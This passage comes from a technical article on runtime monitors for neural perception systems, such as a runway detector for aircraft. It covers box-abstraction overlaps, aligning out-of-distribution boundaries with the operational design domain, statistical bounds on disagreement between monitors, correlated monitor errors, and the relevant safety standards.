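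The same arithmetic works for monitors that enclose activations in boxes. As Wu and colleagues note, the overlap of two boxes is itself a box. If neuron $i$ ranges from $a_i$ to $b_i$ in one box and from $a'_i$ to $b'_i$ in the other, the overlap on that neuron is

$$[\max(a_i, a'_i),\; \min(b_i, b'_i)]$$

Two boxes don't overlap if, for any neuron, the larger of their lower limits exceeds the smaller of their upper limits. Checking two boxes over 500 neurons takes at most 500 such comparisons. Engineers can therefore check before deployment where boxes of correct predictions overlap with boxes of mistakes. The monitor would return "uncertain" in those regions.

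Gaps between boxes are harder to measure. Wu and colleagues divide the large box around all the recorded points into equal cells and count how many of them the smaller boxes touch. In their example with five points and two neurons, two small boxes touch 7 of 25 cells, so at least 72% of the large box lies outside both. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and the boxes may overlap in complicated ways, so they calculate only upper and lower estimates and consider overlaps between two boxes at a time. The monitor rejects any activation that falls in a gap, so a gap becomes a defect if ordinary images often produce activations there.

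### Aligning the OOD boundary with the ODD

Monitors can also contradict the specification. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (2023) proposes two requirements on where an OOD monitor draws its boundary. Let $A$ be the set of images that the monitor accepts, $O$ the images that comply with the ODD, and $C$ those on which the network is certain of its answer. Then

$$A \subseteq O, \qquad A \subseteq C$$

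If the ODD excludes snow, for example, the monitor must not accept snowy images, even if the training set contained some. The requirements don't relate $O$ to $C$, so a network may be certain outside its ODD and uncertain inside it. It may also be certain and wrong. A monitor that rejects every image satisfies both requirements, so engineers also need to limit how much the monitor reduces availability.

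The first requirement is needed even when an ODD monitor already checks for compliance. The runway system's ODD monitor can't detect fog, which the ODD excludes, so the OOD monitor would have to reject every foggy image. In the study's tests, it accepted 60% of images with mild fog, 21% with medium fog and 5% with severe fog. Each accepted image is an inconsistency between the monitor and the specification, even if the detector reads the image correctly.

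Engineers can't prove the first requirement geometrically because the two boundaries use different measurements. The runway's ODD limits the flight path, while the OOD monitor measures properties of the image, so engineers have to use examples instead. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) recommends a similar procedure for components that estimate a model's uncertainty. Engineers describe the permitted conditions in words and separately collect inputs that belong inside, outside and near the border. If an outside example meets the written description, or an inside example fails it, the two are inconsistent, and the description may be what needs correcting.

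Another option is to derive the ODD boundary from data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) presents a method that uses recorded examples to calculate how strongly a set of conditions belongs to the domain. The same examples always give the same boundary, whatever their order, and the method gives cautious estimates where there are few examples. According to the paper, a fully faithful reconstruction of the domain isn't always possible. A boundary derived from the detector's training images would be a poor check on an OOD monitor built from those images, because both would have the same gaps.

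### How much agreement can a test show?

For learned monitors with the same duty, such as two networks that both look for fog, no table lists every possible decision. Bensalem and colleagues explain that formal verification methods can't handle large networks and that learned components lack complete specifications, so they argue for statistical guarantees. The quantity to limit is the disagreement rate

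$$d = \sum_x O_p(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{m_1(x) \neq m_2(x)\}$$

where $O_p(x)$ is the probability of meeting input $x$ in operation and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the monitors differ and 0 otherwise. Bensalem and colleagues use the same form to define a network's error rate.

If 3,000 independent inputs produce no disagreements, the confidence bound used earlier for false alarms supports an upper limit of 0.1% on the disagreement rate, at 95% confidence. Even a few disagreements considerably increase the number of inputs needed to support the same limit.

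| Disagreements found | Upper limit with 3,000 inputs | Inputs needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.35% | about 10,500 |

Engineers have to fix the number of inputs in advance. If they keep adding images until the result passes, the stated confidence no longer holds.

Video frames are not independent inputs. At ten images a second, 3,000 frames cover five minutes of video, or about four approaches. If the monitors agreed on every frame, engineers would have only four approaches without a disagreement, and the true share of approaches with at least one could still be as high as 53%. To limit that share to 0.1%, they need about 3,000 independent approaches, preferably to many different runways.

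As with false alarms, a low overall disagreement rate can hide a high rate in one condition, such as dusk, so the test images should match the operator's mix of conditions.

Engineers must also define what counts as agreement. Aslam and colleagues' monitor for a model car compares its two object lists using thresholds they set through tests. A generous threshold makes agreement easy, so engineers should verify the rate on different data from the data they used to set the threshold.

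None of this applies to monitors with different tasks. The runway study's OOD and OMS monitors gave different results on about 25% of uncorrupted images. Adjusting them until they agreed would remove the reason for having both.

### Agreement without correctness

Two monitors can agree because both are right or because both are wrong. Suppose each answers the same yes-or-no question, such as whether there is fog in the image, and that their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$. They disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right, so the share of inputs on which both are wrong is

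$$b = \frac{e_1 + e_2 - d}{2}$$

If two monitors each have an error rate of 2% and disagree on 0.1% of inputs, both are wrong on 1.95% of inputs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.04%, and they would disagree on 3.9%. A very low disagreement rate between monitors that are known to make mistakes is a warning sign, because it means they make nearly all the same mistakes.

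Rare errors make the problem harder to notice. Suppose the detector is wrong on 30 of 3,000 images, and two monitors miss the same 15 errors and never disagree. They pass the test for a 0.1% limit, but half of the detector's errors go undetected. Engineers can test for errors that both monitors miss only by comparing the monitors' decisions with the correct answers, on enough images that the detector gets wrong.

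### What standards require

Safety standards give engineers a framework for these checks. According to Bensalem and colleagues, standards such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and DO-178C for aviation software support a mature process for handling hazards caused by malfunctions. A perception model can also cause harm without malfunctioning, because it isn't good enough, and ISO 21448 addresses this problem in road vehicles.

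Aslam and colleagues point out that both road-vehicle standards assume a complete specification of requirements, which perception models trained on large data sets don't have. But engineers can completely specify the eight-row table of rules for combining alarms and test it like any other software.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's monitoring targets guide the choice of monitors, but they don't by themselves determine what action to take when the monitors' outputs differ. In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues judged that guidelines and standards for learned components offered only high-level principles and left concrete methods to interpretation. Their assessment predates ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, published in December 2024.

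Engineers can still put the combination into the safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. They could treat it as a separate component and use the procedure that Hodge and colleagues describe for machine-learning components to give it a requirement such as "no additional alarm shall lead to a less cautious action". The evidence for that requirement would remain valid after they retrained the detector, because the table doesn't depend on the network, but they would have to repeat the box comparisons and any agreement tests on monitors that use the network's activations or outputs.
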